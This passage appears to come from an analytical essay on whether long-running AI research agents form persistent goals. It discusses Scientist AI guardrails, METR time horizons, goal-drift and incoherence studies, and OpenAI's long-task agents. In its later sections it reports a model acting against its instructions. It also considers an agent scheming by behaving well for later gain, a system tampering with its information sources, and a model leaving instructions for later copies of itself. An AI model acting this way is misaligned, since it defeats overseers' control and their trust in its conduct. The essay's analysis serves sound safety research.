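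Bengio and colleagues' own research cycle also contains feedback, because people perform the suggested experiments and add the results to the data. If a laboratory always followed the top suggestion, the laboratory and the AI would together form a loop much like the one in Kosmos, except that it would be directed at gaining information, whatever the answer turned out to be. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a system might find ways to tamper with its sources of information. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and propose excluding such tampering from the experiments the system may consider.

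The Scientist AI paper argues that science does not necessarily require agents and cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a strong example of useful AI without an obvious goal, but it addresses one well-defined problem. The paper is a research plan and has no discoveries to compare with those of Kosmos, so nobody can yet say how much performance a laboratory would give up by choosing the safer design.

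A laboratory might be able to use an agent and a Scientist AI together. Bengio and colleagues also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the risk is too high. A developer could run this check before every task in a system like Kosmos.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR provides the best-known measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then has AI agents attempt it. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the probability of success for tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

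METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, a correction to METR's analysis lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore can't show whether the strongest models are close to managing a month-long project.

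When they launched Kosmos, Rodriques and Hinks argued that evaluations like these are probably too simple, because the longest task an agent can manage depends heavily on the kind of task. METR had estimated that GPT-4o could handle agentic tasks of 4 to 15 minutes, but PaperQA2, an earlier literature agent based on GPT-4o, could write well-cited Wikipedia articles that would surely take a person longer. Rodriques and Hinks also thought GPT-5 was producing mathematical proofs that would take a person more than four hours.

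The objection is right that one number shouldn't be applied to every kind of work, but the examples don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. Writing a Wikipedia article consists largely of finding and summarising sources, which software can divide into small jobs, while debugging a program may require one long chain of connected decisions. Similarly, a Kosmos run may contain 166 analyses that would each take a person two hours, but completing these is very different from completing one analysis that would take a person 332 hours.

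PaperQA2 is good evidence for Drexler's view. If a model with a time horizon of minutes can help produce work that would take a person hours, the software around it can extend what it achieves without changing the model's aims.

METR's figures also measure tasks by how long they take people. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person would, so the figure doesn't show that it kept working towards something for 16 hours. Someone else sets every task, and each attempt ends. Drexler could interpret a longer horizon as a more capable service, while Soares would see it as a sign of stronger wanting, since longer tasks contain more obstacles. The measurements fit both interpretations, so they can't settle the disagreement.

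### Goal drift and incoherence

Studies of goal drift are closer to the question because they test whether an agent keeps to its assigned objective. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then pushed them towards competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as the text got longer.

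These models are old, but the finding suggests one reason long research runs use short rollouts. Each new agent has less earlier text to copy from, so a system can stay on its question for longer than its models would alone.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether models fail consistently or erratically. It divides a model's error into bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the part that changes between them. It defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

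Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 14, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The second model's mistakes look much less like the pursuit of a wrong target.

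Across the tasks and models in the study, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. This counts against a simple version of Soares's prediction, that models on long tasks become more consistent in pursuing something people did not ask for.

However, incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while bias, the consistent part of the error, also gets worse. If bias and variance each contribute 2 units of error, incoherence is 50%. If bias then doubles to 4 and variance grows to 12, incoherence rises to 75%. The measure also covers only errors on the task itself, so it would not detect an aim that had no effect on the answers.

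Goal drift is ambiguous for a similar reason. Suppose a scientist asks an agent to study liver scarring, and after several hours it is reading about psoriasis. It may have lost track of the question, followed an interesting paper, or been trained in a way that left it preferring some other kind of result. The drift shows only that the agent pursued the assigned objective weakly, and doesn't rule out that it had another aim.

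Perfect adherence to the objective is ambiguous too, since an agent might keep to it because it has no other aim or because it is scheming and expects to gain something later by behaving well.

A better test would look at where agents drift. Researchers could give the same agent ten unrelated objectives and run each one several times. If the runs drifted in different directions, distraction would be the likely explanation. If they all drifted towards the same outcome, and returned to it after the researchers put obstacles in the way, that would be evidence of an aim that did not come from the prompt.

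Drift is also poor evidence against Soares, even if it suggests that current models don't want things very much. He argues that weak wanting and poor performance on long tasks go together, so an agent that loses its objective and then fails fits his view. A system that succeeded at long, unpredictable projects without steadily pursuing a goal, either in its models or as a whole, would be harder for him to explain. Kosmos is not such a system, because as a whole it keeps returning to the scientist's question.

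### Long tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

This suggests that people often supply some of the persistence that Soares expects an AI to need. A researcher who puts a stuck agent back on course has dealt with the obstacle and remembered the target, so the two share the success. But an intervention could be anything from giving the agent access to a file to replacing its whole approach, and only the latter would be much evidence that the agent can't pursue an objective alone. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents failed.

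In July 2026, OpenAI also reported that a model designed for long tasks had acted against its instructions. This is evidence that a system given an objective and some rules may not obey the rules. It fits Soares's concern that a system good at getting past obstacles may treat a restriction as another obstacle.

A model can break a rule because it is pursuing the assigned task too single-mindedly, and that pursuit can end with the task, so a broken rule does not show that the model had a persistent goal. Evidence for a persistent goal would have to connect separate runs. For example, investigators might find that the model broke different rules on unrelated tasks to get the same result, or that it left instructions for later copies of itself to continue something no user had requested.
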